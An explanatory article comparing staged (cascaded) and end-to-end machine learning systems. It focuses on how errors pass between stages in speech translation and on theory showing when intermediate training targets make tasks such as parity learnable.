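# Error propagation in staged machine learning systems compared with end-to-end training

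## How errors pass from one stage to the next

Engineers can build a machine learning system that turns one kind of data into another by chaining several models, each trained for its own job, or by training one model to go from raw input to final output. The choice comes up in speech translation, document reading, robotics, driving and software agents based on language models. It also matters to some proposals for making AI safe, because a system in stages has intermediate results that a person can inspect. An early mistake in a chain can spoil everything after it, which is the standard complaint about stages. A chain can also lose accuracy in other ways, and the damage is often quite different from what simple arithmetic suggests.

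In speech translation, a speech recognizer might turn a recording of spoken Vietnamese into Vietnamese text, which a translation model then turns into English. This is a cascade, a system in which each stage takes the previous stage's output as its input. The interface is what one stage passes to the next, in this case a transcript. In a car it might be a list of detected objects, and between two neural networks it can be a vector, a list of numbers with no obvious meaning to a human reader. A direct model instead maps the recording to English text without producing an explicit transcript. Direct models rely on end-to-end training, which adjusts all of a system's parameters to improve the final output. Cascades can also use it through joint training, which keeps the transcript, or something like it, and trains both stages together on the translation task.

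### Three faults

In *Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise*, a survey of three decades of work, Sperber and Paulik (2020) separate three problems that people tend to group together as error propagation when a cascade performs badly. The distinction is useful well beyond speech.

Error propagation, in the strict sense, occurs when a mistake in one stage causes a mistake in a later one. *PiDA* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Vietnamese. The speaker describes something breaking apart with little or no effect, but the recognizer replaced *ít* ("little") with the similar-sounding *ích* ("useful"). The translation model then correctly translated the wrong text, producing "break up usefully or without effect".

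Information loss occurs when an interface leaves out something the final task needs, even if every stage is correct. *Speech is More Than Words* (2024) gives the example "These are German teachers." Stress on "German" means people who teach German (*Deutschlehrer*), while stress on "teachers" means teachers from Germany (*deutsche Lehrer*). (The paper's table swaps the two English glosses.) The transcript is the same in both cases, so a better recognizer would not help. Punctuation preserves a little of what the voice conveys, such as the difference between a statement and a question, but not which word is stressed.

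Training mismatch occurs when a stage is trained on clean inputs but receives imperfect ones in use. For example, a translation model trained on edited prose must, in a cascade, handle wrong words, missing punctuation and false starts. The Vietnamese experiments allow a rough estimate of the effect. Nguyen and colleagues scored translations with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches a human reference. After further training on clean transcripts, their translation model scored 33.04 on clean transcripts and 26.25 on a recognizer's output, a drop of 6.79 points. After further training on real recognizer output instead, it scored 28.06 on recognizer output, recovering 1.81 points with no change to the recognizer. That recovery, about a quarter of the drop, looks like the share due to training mismatch. Most of the rest is presumably due to wrong words that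 training on noisy text could not correct. Training on recognizer output also lowered the score on clean transcripts to 32.00.

The effect does not always appear. *Coupling Speech Encoders with Downstream Text Models* (2024) describes a very similar experiment for English and German, using a recognizer that got roughly one word in ten wrong, and found that switching to recognizer output made no difference. The reason the two results differ is not obvious.

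### Multiplying accuracies

Suppose a cascade has three stages, each right 95% of the time, and the final output is right only when all three are. If the failures are independent, the system is right with probability

$$0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 0.857,$$

or 85.7%. Ten such stages give about 60%. This is the calculation behind most warnings about long chains, and it leaves out recovery. A translation model may well produce the right English from a transcript with a misspelled word in it. If the rest of the system absorbs half of each stage's errors, each stage does lasting damage only 2.5% of the time, and the result is

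$$0.975 \times 0.975 \times 0.975 \approx 0.927,$$

or 92.7%. (This is slightly generous, because nothing comes after the third stage to absorb its errors. With recovery for the first two stages only, the figure is 90.3%.)

A later stage can recover from many of an earlier stage's errors when they are few, but recovery is poor when they are many. In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, Jung and Choi (2026) synthesized 1,500 spoken questions in Korean, added increasing levels of noise, and gave large language models the speech recognizer's transcripts along with a passage containing the answer. When the recognizer got 7% of characters wrong, the language models kept about 96% of the score they reached with the true question text. When it got half of them wrong, they kept 67%. These shares were similar for all four language models tested, although some were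 much better at the task than others, which suggests that a stronger second stage does not necessarily make up for a weak first one.

It also depends on which errors. A slip that turns "the Qing dynasty" into "the first dynasty" changes the question altogether, however few characters it involves. In the Vietnamese data, substituted words that sounded like the right one did clear harm to the translation, while substitutions with no resemblance in sound had no statistically significant effect. One possible reason is that a plausible wrong word leaves the translation model with no sign that anything is amiss. (The category of unrelated words also includes some alignment errors, which would make it look more harmless than it is.)

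The other weak point in the product is independence. A rare place name is hard for the recognizer and hard for the translation model too, since it is rare in both sets of training data. The exact expression, where $R_i$ means that stage $i$ is right, is

$$P(\text{all right}) = P(R_1)\,P(R_2 \mid R_1)\,P(R_3 \mid R_1, R_2).$$

Provided that each of the three stages is still 95% accurate in use, the system is right 95% of the time if they all fail on the same inputs and 85% of the time if no two ever fail together. The 85.7% that comes from assuming independent errors is near the bottom of that range. Errors that cluster on hard inputs make the system's actual accuracy higher than 85.7%.

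Stages are often less accurate in use than in testing, because engineers usually measure them on clean inputs. If the first stage is 95% accurate but the second and third reach only 85% on the messier inputs they receive, even when the previous stage has made no outright mistake, the system's accuracy is $0.95 \times 0.85 \times 0.85$, or about 69%. Accuracy also depends on the unit counted. A recognizer that gets 95% of words right would get an entire twenty-word sentence right only about 36% of the time if its errors were independent.

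Errors from two models can even cancel when both feed a third. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) constructs a case in which they cancel completely, so the third model makes no mistakes. Replacing one of the first two models with a flawless version makes the third worse, even after retraining, because the flaw carried information necessary for the third model's predictions. Knowing the accuracy of each part is therefore not enough to work out the accuracy of the whole system.

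### What a hard decision costs

A speech recognizer typically assigns probabilities to many possible transcripts, but an ordinary cascade passes only the most probable one to the translation model. Suppose there are three transcripts, with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The first leads to translation A, and the other two both lead to translation B. The cascade outputs A, even though B has a 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60 probability of being right. It produces the less likely translation even though the recognizer's probabilities are accurate and the translation model has made no mistake.

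Getting B requires a sum over transcripts. With $x$ for the recording, $t$ for a transcript and $y$ for a translation,

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_t P(y \mid t)\,P(t \mid x).$$

In the example, $P(y \mid t)$ is 1 for the translation that a transcript leads to and 0 for the other. The formula assumes that $y$ is independent of the recording $x$ given the transcript $t$. Without that assumption, the first factor would be $P(y \mid t, x)$, which differs from $P(y \mid t)$ in the case of the German teachers. Summing over transcripts therefore fixes the problem of the hard decision but does not reduce information loss. There are also far too many possible transcripts to sum over, so systems that attempt the sum use a short list of candidates or a compact graph of them.

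*When End-to-End is Overkill* (2025) shows that the candidates a recognizer discards can include better text for translation than the one it ranks first. Translating the top-ranked transcript scored 32.9 BLEU, while translating whichever candidate had the fewest word errors scored 36.0. A deployed system couldn't simply gain those 3.1 points this way, because finding that candidate requires the correct transcript.

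### The data processing inequality

There is a general argument for direct models, and it rests on a basic theorem of information theory. The data processing inequality states that processing a signal cannot add information about the thing one wants to know. In symbols, let $Y$ be the right answer, $X$ the raw input, and $T$ anything computed from $X$ alone, so that $Y \to X \to T$ is a Markov chain ($T$ depends on $Y$ only through $X$). Then

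$$I(X;Y) \ge I(T;Y),$$

where the mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the average amount by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, calls the difference between the two sides the "acoustic surplus" when $X$ is audio and $T$ is its transcript. Where it is close to zero, as it should be for most factual questions, a transcript is all that the next stage needs. The surplus covers two faults at once, because $T$ here is the recognizer's actual output: it includes what recognition errors destroyed as well as what even a perfect transcript leaves out.

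By the data processing inequality, the best possible system working from the recording is at least as good as the best possible system working from the transcript. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) proves the corresponding result for a two-class classifier that knows the true probabilities and always picks the more probable class. In practice the true probabilities are unknown, so a real system has to estimate them from examples, and the inequality doesn't cover how well it does so.

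The same paper shows that an extra stage can then help. The setting is deliberately simple. Each of two classes is a cloud of points in $d$ dimensions, normally distributed around its own centre. The classifier estimates the two centres from $N$ labelled examples per class and assigns each new point to the nearer centre. A preliminary stage compresses every point to $k < d$ dimensions while keeping the direction that separates the classes. Write $S$ for the squared distance from each centre to the midpoint between them, relative to the noise variance, and $Q(z)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The error rate without the extra stage is approximately

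$$Q\left(\frac{\sqrt{S}}{\sqrt{1 + \left(\frac{d}{2S}+1\right)\frac{1}{N} + \frac{d}{4S}\cdot\frac{1}{N^2}}}\right),$$

and with the extra stage $k$ replaces $d$. That makes the denominator smaller and the error rate lower for every finite $N$. With $S = 2.25$, $d = 2000$, $k = 1000$ and 100 examples per class, the formula gives about 26% errors without the extra stage and 20% with it. As $N$ grows, both approach 6.7% and the advantage disappears. The compression adds nothing to what any single point reveals about its class. It spares the classifier from estimating a thousand coordinates that don't matter.

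The compressing stage has to learn which direction to keep, and Turgeman and Tirer show that it can learn this from unlabelled data. In one of their image experiments, the preliminary stage was a denoiser trained on 15,000 clean pictures from outside the classifier's training set, and it also reduced errors. A speech cascade has a similar advantage, because its recognizer can learn from transcribed speech and its translation model from translated text, both of which are much easier to obtain than recordings paired with translations.

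A cascade can be easier to learn than a direct model, even when both have the same training data. In *Attention-Passing Models for Robust and Data-Efficient End-to-End Speech Translation*, Sperber, Neubig and colleagues (2019) compared a cascade with a direct model of very similar design on Spanish telephone calls, training both on the same transcripts and translations. With all 139,000 training sentences, the direct model scored 35.30 BLEU and the cascade 32.45. With half the sentences, the direct model fell behind, scoring 24.68 to the cascade's 26.52, and it stayed behind when they cut the data further.

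Wu and colleagues have a decomposition that puts both sides of this in one line. For a cascade of two stages, the excess error over the best conceivable system is

$$\text{upstream error} + \text{approximation error} + \text{estimation error}.$$

Upstream error comes from information lost at the interface, which even an ideal second stage could not recover. The data processing inequality concerns this term, which is never negative. Approximation error arises when the ideal second stage lies outside the chosen family of models. Estimation error arises when there is too little training data, or the training is too imperfect, to find the best model in that family. A direct model has no upstream error, but it may have more approximation and estimation error. An interface is worth having when it reduces those two errors by more than the upstream error it adds.

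### Four training regimes

Which faults a system suffers from depends a good deal on how its makers train it.

Developers can train the stages separately, the recognizer on recordings with transcripts and the translation model on texts with translations, and combine them only when the system is used. All three faults are then possible. Developers of large systems may have little choice but to train the stages this way. Wu and colleagues point out that some models come from outside suppliers, some need retraining every few hours and others hardly ever, and one model may supply its output to thousands of others.

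A modest change is to train each later stage on the real outputs of the earlier ones. Engineers run the finished recognizer over the training recordings and train the translation model on the resulting transcripts. This directly addresses training mismatch and lets the translation model learn which mistakes the recognizer tends to make. It can't restore information missing from the transcripts, and engineers may have to repeat the process if a new recognizer makes different mistakes.

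Joint training with an interface goes further by using errors in the final translation to adjust the recognizer as well. A transcript is made of discrete words, but the usual training method needs quantities that vary smoothly, so designers pass on continuous values instead, such as the recognizer's internal vectors. *Tight Integrated End-to-End Training for Cascaded Speech Translation* (2020) proposes a cascade of this sort, which keeps a representation of the transcript and is trained partly end to end. However, *Does Joint Training Really Help Cascaded Speech Translation?* (2022) reports no significant improvement over an ordinary cascade once both stages had been separately trained further on material from the right domain.

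The remaining option is a direct model, which produces no intermediate transcript that could contain errors and has direct access to the speaker's voice. It needs recordings paired with translations, and because these are scarce, developers often create them by running machine translation on existing transcripts. Sperber and Paulik warn that this training data can bring back the cascade's problems. Errors can also compound over time within a single model. For instance, a robot controller's early mistakes can lead it into situations where further mistakes are more likely.

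Some designs fall in between. A model can write a transcript and then translate using both the transcript and the audio, which is $P(y \mid t, x)$ in the notation above. Such a model may still ignore the audio, and *Listening or Reading?* (2025) tests whether it uses the audio at all or just translates its own transcript.

### The oracle test and the matched comparison

Researchers measure how much one stage's errors lower the final score with an oracle test, in which they replace that stage's output with the correct answer and leave everything else unchanged. When Sperber and colleagues gave their cascade correct transcripts of the Spanish telephone calls, its score rose from 32.45 to 58.15 BLEU. When they instead added a further 10% of random errors to the recognizer's output, the score fell to 25.67. They also ran the oracle test on a jointly trained version, in which the second stage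 works from the recognizer's internal states, and its score rose from 34.36 to 56.60. Joint training had left most of the sensitivity to recognition errors in place.

The test cannot detect information loss, because a correct transcript lacks the speaker's stress just as a faulty one does. The correct transcript may also contain words that nobody could make out from the recording, in which case no recognizer could reach the oracle score. And the correct output is not always the best input for the next stage. *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026) reports that commercial models translated automatic transcripts better than human ones in all eight languages studied, though open-source cascades did better with human transcripts. The speech was full of hesitations and restarts, and a likely explanation is that the human transcripts kept them all while the recognizers removed some.

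A large oracle gain can also be misleading, because a partial improvement to the same stage may not improve the final result. Wu and colleagues studied a system that estimates distances from a pair of cameras and then detects cars. Giving the detector the true distances raised its score from 39.91 to 68.06. They then trained an estimator with a lower average distance error (1.21 instead of 1.28) and retrained the detector to go with it, but the detection score fell to 38.75. The new estimator was more accurate for nearby objects but less accurate for distant ones, and most cars in the data were far away.

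None of this settles whether a direct model would do better. A fair test compares a cascade and a direct model that share the same underlying components, because otherwise a difference in score may only reflect a better language model in one of them. Billa compared Ultravox, a language model that takes audio as input, with two cascades on commonsense questions, and measured how often their answers coincided on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.65 with a cascade that used a different language model and 0.78 with one that used the same language model, so part of the apparent effect of processing audio directly came from the difference in language models.

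The cleanest comparison comes from a single model, SeamlessM4T, which can translate speech directly or write a transcript first. *Speech is More Than Words* tests it on pairs of recordings with the same words but different delivery. A system solves a pair when its translation of each recording fits that recording's reference better than the other recording's reference. Averaged over three target languages, SeamlessM4T solved 13.1% of pairs when translating directly and 8.9% when using a transcript. The transcript route was very slightly better on general translation quality. Using a transcript therefore does lose information, but translating directly recovered only a little of it in this model.

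Cascades and direct models are often only approximately matched, so a gap between their scores may not come entirely from errors passed between stages. Jung and Choi compared their cascade with a direct model built on nearly the same language model. On clean speech the direct model scored 0.850 and the cascade 0.813. But the cascade's language model scored only 0.819 when given the true text of the question, so transcription errors can account for very little of the gap. The rest probably comes from differences in how the two language models were trained. Under the heaviest noise the gap grew to 0.112, and transcription errors are a much more likely cause there.

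## Small tasks that a network learns only with intermediate targets

A direct model has no interface between stages where information can be lost, but training can still fail to find good parameters even when they exist. Researchers have built small tasks that isolate this failure. Each half of such a task is easy to learn alone, but a network trained only on the final answer makes little or no progress until researchers supply targets for the halfway point.

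### Three shapes in a picture

*Knowledge Matters*, by Gülçehre and Bengio (2016, first posted online in 2013), gives an early example. Each image has 64 × 64 black or white pixels and contains three small block shapes of ten possible kinds. Each shape has one of four orientations and one of two sizes, and sits in its own cell of an 8 × 8 grid. The system must output 1 if all three shapes are of the same kind, whatever their size and orientation, and 0 otherwise.

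Gülçehre and Bengio tried support vector machines, decision trees, nearest neighbours and several kinds of neural network. Nearly all misclassified about half of the test images, which is no better than guessing. Some had memorized the training images.

They also built a network in two parts. The lower part applies the same small network to each of the 64 cells and produces 11 numbers per cell, and the upper part turns all those numbers into an answer. They first trained the whole network with the final answer as the only target. In a second method, they trained the lower part to name what was in each cell (one of the ten shapes, or nothing), then trained the upper part on the lower part's output. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers on test images for each method.

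| Method | 20,000 training images | 40,000 | 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 49.8 | 49.8 | 49.8 |
| Two-part network, final answer only | 48.6 | 36.0 | 12.4 |
| Two-part network, shape labels first | 30.7 | 3.1 | 0.01 |

A larger, heavily tuned two-part network reached 6.7% error with 80,000 images and no shape labels, so the labels were not strictly necessary. But they helped more than a large amount of extra data, since another run without them still had 27.5% error after over a million freshly generated images. The labels could also be removed early in training. After one pass through the data with shape labels, the network got 39% of test images wrong, and further training on the final answer alone brought that to zero by the 18th pass.

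Part of the failure came from the training methods of the time. Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, got 1% error from the same 80,000 images with a small generic network and no shape labels, using newer techniques such as batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network during training. They then made a harder puzzle in which eight symbols of four kinds must all pair off. A standard image network, ResNet-34, averaged 79% accuracy on it after 100 million examples. A network they designed with the puzzle in mind reached 100%, again without intermediate labels. A suitable architecture can evidently substitute in part for intermediate labels, though choosing one requires knowledge of the task.

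### Why the final answer gives a weak signal

Neural networks learn by following a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the parameters most reduce the error. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah argue that for tasks like this, the gradient contains almost no information about what to learn.

In one experiment, each input is a set of $k$ small images, each showing one straight line. An image's label is +1 if its line slopes upwards and −1 if it slopes downwards, and the correct output is the product of the $k$ labels. One network scores each image and a second combines the scores. Trained end to end for 20,000 steps, the system learned the task for one or two images and failed completely for three. When the slope of each line was an additional target, the system learned the task within 2,500 steps, even for larger sets.

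A simplified version of the system shows where the signal goes. Let $y_j$ be the slope label of image $j$ and $s_j$ the first network's score for it. Suppose the system's output is just the product $s_1 s_2 \cdots s_k$, and training tries to increase its average agreement with $y_1 y_2 \cdots y_k$. If the images are independent, the average gradient for the first network's parameters $w$ is

$$k\,\rho^{\,k-1}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[y\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial w}\right], \qquad \text{where } \rho = \mathbb{E}[y\,s].$$

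The expectation on the left is the gradient that slope labels would give directly. The number $\rho$ measures how well the scores already match the slopes, and it is close to zero in an untrained network. With $\rho = 0.05$, the end-to-end gradient is 10% as large as the direct one for two images, 0.75% for three and 0.05% for four. Individual examples can still produce large gradients, but these nearly cancel when averaged. The problem disappears once $\rho$ is large, which may be why a single pass with shape labels was enough for Gülçehre and Bengio's network.

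Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose the correct rule $h$ is one of a large family $\mathcal{H}$, and let $F_h(w)$ be the average error when $h$ supplies the labels. They measure how much the gradient depends on the rule:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \mathbb{E}_h\left\|\nabla F_h(w) - \mathbb{E}_{h'}\nabla F_{h'}(w)\right\|^2.$$

If the gradient is nearly the same whichever rule is correct, following it cannot identify the rule. For a family $\mathcal{H}$ of mutually uncorrelated rules, the gradient's variance across the family is at most $G(w)^2/|\mathcal{H}|$, where $G(w)$ bounds how strongly the network's output responds to its parameters. One such family has $2^d$ rules, each of which outputs whether a particular subset of $d$ bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. With 30 bits the bound is about a billionth of $G(w)^2$, and in experiments networks did no better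 than chance at around 30 bits. A bigger network doesn't remove the difficulty, since the bound applies to any architecture.

The bound shrinks exponentially with $k$ for an idealized version of the sloping lines. In the real experiment, the signal-to-noise ratio measured at the start of training was extremely small for three or more images.

They contrast this explanation with Gülçehre and Bengio's, that training gets stuck in local minima. The two explanations differ less than they seem to, because *Knowledge Matters* uses "effective local minimum" for any place where training stalls. But a weak gradient doesn't fully explain the shapes experiment. Without shape labels, the two-part network reached zero error on its training images and still did badly on new ones, so its gradients were good enough to memorize the training images.

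Parts of a network can also hold each other back when the overall task is trivial. Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, stacked modules that each had to pass on which of ten symbols they received, through a bottleneck of four hidden units. One module has 94 weights and learns easily. Each further module multiplied the training time by roughly ten, and with five modules, eight runs out of ten had not succeeded after a billion gradient computations. (The bottlenecks used sigmoid units, which are prone to weak gradients, so other designs might do better.)

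In a second experiment, a simulated robot had to learn how a small grid world worked and, at the same time, which five moves would take it to a goal. Each was easy to learn alone, but learning both together succeeded in only 47 of 100 runs. In the other runs, the robot ended up turning on the spot, which avoided penalties. Training the model of the world first, on random moves, solved the problem without any human labels. Glasmachers concedes that the examples are somewhat contrived and leaves open whether real systems will have the same limits.

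### A parity example, with the steps shown

These experiments show that intermediate targets can help, but not that they are guaranteed to. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) provides a guarantee. Its main example is parity, where the answer is 1 if a secret half of the input bits contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise.

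Take the eight-bit input 10110100, and let the secret positions be the first, third, sixth and seventh. The bits there are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the answer is 1. The intermediate steps are the parities of pairs:

- the first and third bits, 1 and 1, give 0;
- the sixth and seventh bits, 1 and 0, give 1;
- those two results, 0 and 1, give the answer, 1.

One such task is to tell whether four particular bits of an eight-bit input contain an odd number of 1s, without being told which four. A network trained only on inputs and answers has to find the right set of four positions among 70. It can't get there gradually, because a set with three correct positions gives the right answer on exactly half of all inputs, the same as a set with none correct. A network that also sees the intermediate results can learn them one at a time. The first depends on just two bits, so there are only 28 pairs to consider.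 If the task instead uses 16 bits of a 32-bit input, there are about 601 million possible sets, but only 496 pairs to consider for the first intermediate result.

Wies and colleagues prove that a simple recurrent network, trained on the input followed by the intermediate results and the answer, learns this task in a number of updates that grows only polynomially with the number of bits. Without the intermediate results, the number grows exponentially. This second result applies to full gradient descent, which averages over all the data at each update, but not to the usual method of updating on small random samples, which can learn parities from a specially constructed starting point. In practice, though, a standard transformer (the type of network behind most language models) learned nothing about the 32-bit task in over two million steps without intermediate results, and learned it easily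 with them.

The proof also has to account for training mismatch, because in use the network relies on its own intermediate results rather than correct ones. The final error rate is at most the sum of the individual steps' error rates, each measured with correct inputs. Fifteen steps that each fail 0.1% of the time therefore give a final error rate of at most 1.5%, whether or not the failures are independent.

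The theorem extends to any task that a computer can perform in polynomial time. Such a task can be computed by a circuit of logic gates, and the output of each gate can serve as an intermediate target. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these tasks cannot be learned efficiently from inputs and answers alone. But anyone who can label every gate already has the circuit and does not need to learn the task. Intermediate targets are of more practical interest when people can supply some useful steps without knowing a complete procedure, and the theorem does not show how few steps would be enough.

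### Examples, computing time and proof of safety

More recent theory distinguishes between the training examples and the computing time that intermediate steps might save. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) considers a system that applies a rule $T$ times, adding each output to its input, and gives the last output as the answer. For rules of limited complexity, the number of examples needed to learn from answers alone grows at most linearly with $T$, and can grow that fast. When the training examples also show the intermediate steps, the number grows at most in proportion to $\log T$. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) later showed that with the steps visible, the number need not grow with $T$ at all. With answers alone, almost any rate of growth between none and linear can occur,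 depending on the class of rules.

The difference in computing time can be far larger. Joshi and colleagues study rules that compare a weighted sum of recent bits with a threshold. Linear programming finds a suitable rule in polynomial time when the steps are visible, but no polynomial-time method exists when they are hidden, again under cryptographic assumptions. A modest number of examples may therefore be enough to determine the answer, even though there is no practical way to compute it from them.

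An older paper claims an exponential saving in examples, but mainly for the job of proving that a system is safe. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) start from the fact that checking for a failure rate of $\varepsilon$ by watching the whole system takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ examples, since with far fewer nobody would expect to see a failure. For a car, $\varepsilon$ has to be minute. Now suppose a crash requires three separate failures at once, each with probability at most $10^{-6}$. If earlier failures raise the probability of the next by a factor of at most 1.1, the probability of a crash is at most

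$$1.1^3 \times (10^{-6})^3 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-18}.$$

By their formula, about 23 million examples with none of the three failures would establish this with 99% confidence, whereas testing the whole system directly would take roughly $10^{18}$ examples.

Nearly all of the saving comes from the factor of 1.1. Errors that cluster on hard inputs help a chain whose stages must all be right, as described earlier, but they hurt this design because it relies on the parts not failing together. If 1% of each detector's failures came from a shared condition, such as heavy snow, that defeated two detectors at once, the chance of both failing would be at least one in 100 million instead of about one in a trillion. Checking that this doesn't happen takes the data the method was meant to save. The argument also assumes that the system almost never fails when all its modules work, which rules out serious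 information loss between them. Both authors worked for Mobileye, a company that sells driver-assistance technology and had a commercial interest in modular driving systems.

### Getting the steps without labels

Parity is an extreme case because, unlike in most practical tasks, partial progress does not reduce the error on the final target. In speech translation, for example, a recognizer that gets some words right will usually help the translation model get some of the translation right, so the final target gives the recognizer a usable training signal from early on. Failure on parity is therefore weak evidence that end-to-end training will fail on speech or images.

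A network might also acquire the intermediate skills from other training. Gülçehre and Bengio note that people need no labels for the shapes because they already know a lot about shape. They tried to give the network such knowledge by first training it on unlabeled images, but these came only from the puzzle, and the network's error remained at 50%. Pretraining on internet text draws on broader data, which includes many worked solutions. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) imitates this situation with the parity task, training transformers on a mixture of bare answers and worked examples before rewarding them for correct outputs.

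Easier problems can sometimes replace worked steps. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, analyse a very simple transformer that must follow a path through a graph. They prove that rewarding only correct final answers leads it to work through the path one point at a time, provided the training data contain enough short paths. With too few short paths, learning becomes infeasible.

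Intermediate targets can make a task learnable even when the finished network writes out no steps for a reader to inspect. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports that small transformers trained on parity with only the final answer as a target did no better than chance on inputs longer than eight bits. When they also had a target for the running result at each position, 15 of 18 runs learned to give the answer without writing out any steps. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified transformer, which first learns parity by writing out the steps and then learns to produce the answer in one step.

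## Speech translation: transcribe then translate, or translate directly

A network learning speech translation gets some credit for partial progress, unlike one learning parity, so researchers had reason to hope that a direct model could learn the task from recordings and translations alone. They began building such models around 2016 and have since reached several different conclusions about whether these models beat cascades.

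### The first direct models

A cascade's translations depend heavily on its recognizer, and the usual measure of a recognizer is its word error rate. If it substitutes $S$ words, drops $D$ and inserts $I$, and the correct transcript has $N$ words, then

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}.$$

One wrong word and one missing word in a ten-word sentence give a word error rate of 20%. Every word counts equally, so losing "not" raises the rate as much as losing "well".

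For translations, most of the early comparisons rely on BLEU. It takes the shares $p_1$ to $p_4$ of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in the output that also occur in a human reference, and multiplies their geometric mean by a penalty $B$ for output that is too short:

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot B \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}.$$

BLEU scores from different test sets are not comparable. A word sequence in the output may match any of several reference translations, so a test set with four references gives much higher scores than a test set with one.

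Duong and colleagues built an early direct model in 2016 but did not measure how well it translated. Papers that did measure translation quality reached different conclusions about whether direct models were better than cascades. Weiss and colleagues (2017) found a direct model ahead of a cascade, while Bérard and colleagues (2018) found one behind on audiobooks. Anastasopoulos and Chiang (2018) found the direct model ahead for two of three language pairs. Sperber and colleagues could not match the scores Weiss's group had published, despite considerable effort, and mention another group that had the same problem.

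### Changing the transcript inside a working system

Sperber and colleagues used corrected and degraded transcripts to measure how strongly several designs depend on their transcripts. They used 162 hours of Spanish telephone conversations between strangers, a kind of speech that is hard to recognize. Each system contained a recognizer that wrote a transcript character by character, but the systems differed in what they passed on to the translation step.

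An ordinary cascade passes the recognizer's text to the translation stage, while the basic two-stage model, which allows joint training, passes the recognizer's internal state at each character. That state depends on the characters already written, so any mistakes among them affect it.

The third design, the attention-passing model, was their own proposal. Before writing each character, a recognizer of this kind computes a weighted average of the audio, concentrated on the moment where the character should be. The attention-passing model passes only these averages to the translation stage. Its transcript therefore affects which stretches of sound reach that stage, but the characters themselves are not passed on. A fourth version restores the internal states through "cross connections" and blanks them out half the time in training so that the translation stage does not rely on them too heavily.

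The table gives BLEU scores, with changes relative to the middle column. (The percentages printed in the paper are smaller for the gains, because they divide by the altered score and not by the original one.)

| System | Correct transcript | Recognizer's transcript | 10% random errors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 58.15 (+79%) | 32.45 | 25.67 (−21%) |
| Basic two-stage model | 56.60 (+65%) | 34.36 | 28.81 (−16%) |
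| Attention-passing model | 40.70 (+15%) | 35.31 | 31.96 (−9%) |
| Attention-passing with cross connections | 58.29 (+59%) | 36.70 | 30.48 (−17%) |

The plain attention-passing model is by far the least sensitive to errors. Sperber and colleagues found that the attention patterns for the first 100 test sentences hardly changed when they forced the recognizer to output the correct transcript. The recognizer can apparently attend to the right part of the audio even when it outputs the wrong word.

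The attention-passing model is less sensitive to transcript errors, but correcting its transcripts by hand would also do little to improve its translations. Given a perfect transcript, it scores only 40.70, about 17 points below the cascade, because its translation stage still has to work out the words from the sound.

Sensitivity to errors is also a poor predictor of which system is best. The version with cross connections is nearly as sensitive as the basic two-stage model, but it scores highest on ordinary recognizer output, 1.4 points above the direct model's 35.30. Even with the extra errors, it scores well above the cascade.

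The errors added for the right-hand column were random, but real recognizers tend to confuse words that sound alike, and in the Vietnamese data described earlier those were the harmful substitutions. The column may therefore be misleading about how much a worse recognizer would reduce translation quality. The table omits the direct model because it produces no transcript to which errors could be added.

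### Near parity, then a return to cascades

In *Cascade versus Direct Speech Translation* (2021), Bentivogli and colleagues concluded that the gap between the two approaches had closed. They compared strong systems of both kinds translating from English into German, Italian and Spanish, and had professional translators correct the output. The systems differed slightly in the kinds of errors they made, but not enough for people to tell them apart or to prefer either one.

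The International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT) runs an annual campaign in which teams translate the same recordings. The 2025 edition had 32 teams (Abdulmumin, McCrae et al., 2025, *Findings of the IWSLT 2025 Evaluation Campaign*). *The Effectiveness of Speech Modality Integration into LLMs* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert et al., 2025) reviews the 2024 and 2025 campaigns and reports that cascades again outperformed direct models across several language pairs and recording conditions. The strongest cascades combined a large pretrained speech recognizer with a large language model.

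That combination probably explains much of the reversal. Large language models became very good at translating text, and a team with a cascade could put a new one after its speech recognizer without retraining anything, which a team with a direct model could not do.

Campaign results are not matched comparisons, though, and the winning cascade may simply come from a team with more computing power.

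Teams continued to favour cascades in 2026, at least for simultaneous translation, where the system translates while the speaker is still talking. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) notes the success of cascades the year before and describes another one. *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment* (2026) cites two more among that year's entries, Pinch-AST and a system from the NeMo team. These choices suggest that the teams expected cascades to work well, but they don't show which design performed best.

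IWSLT's *Offline ST track* (2026) still accepts both staged and end-to-end systems for offline translation, where systems have the whole recording. Under its rules, an end-to-end model may not produce intermediate text, and every part it uses to translate must have been trained on the full task, from speech to translation. Those parts may also be trained on other tasks, but the system may not use a separate language model to re-rank the output.

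Cascades also do well when the output is speech. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) tests 1,248 configurations and finds that no architecture is best at everything. But for medical dialogues, human judges preferred a chain of recognition, translation and speech synthesis 70% of the time, in both language directions. An end-to-end model came second with 17%.

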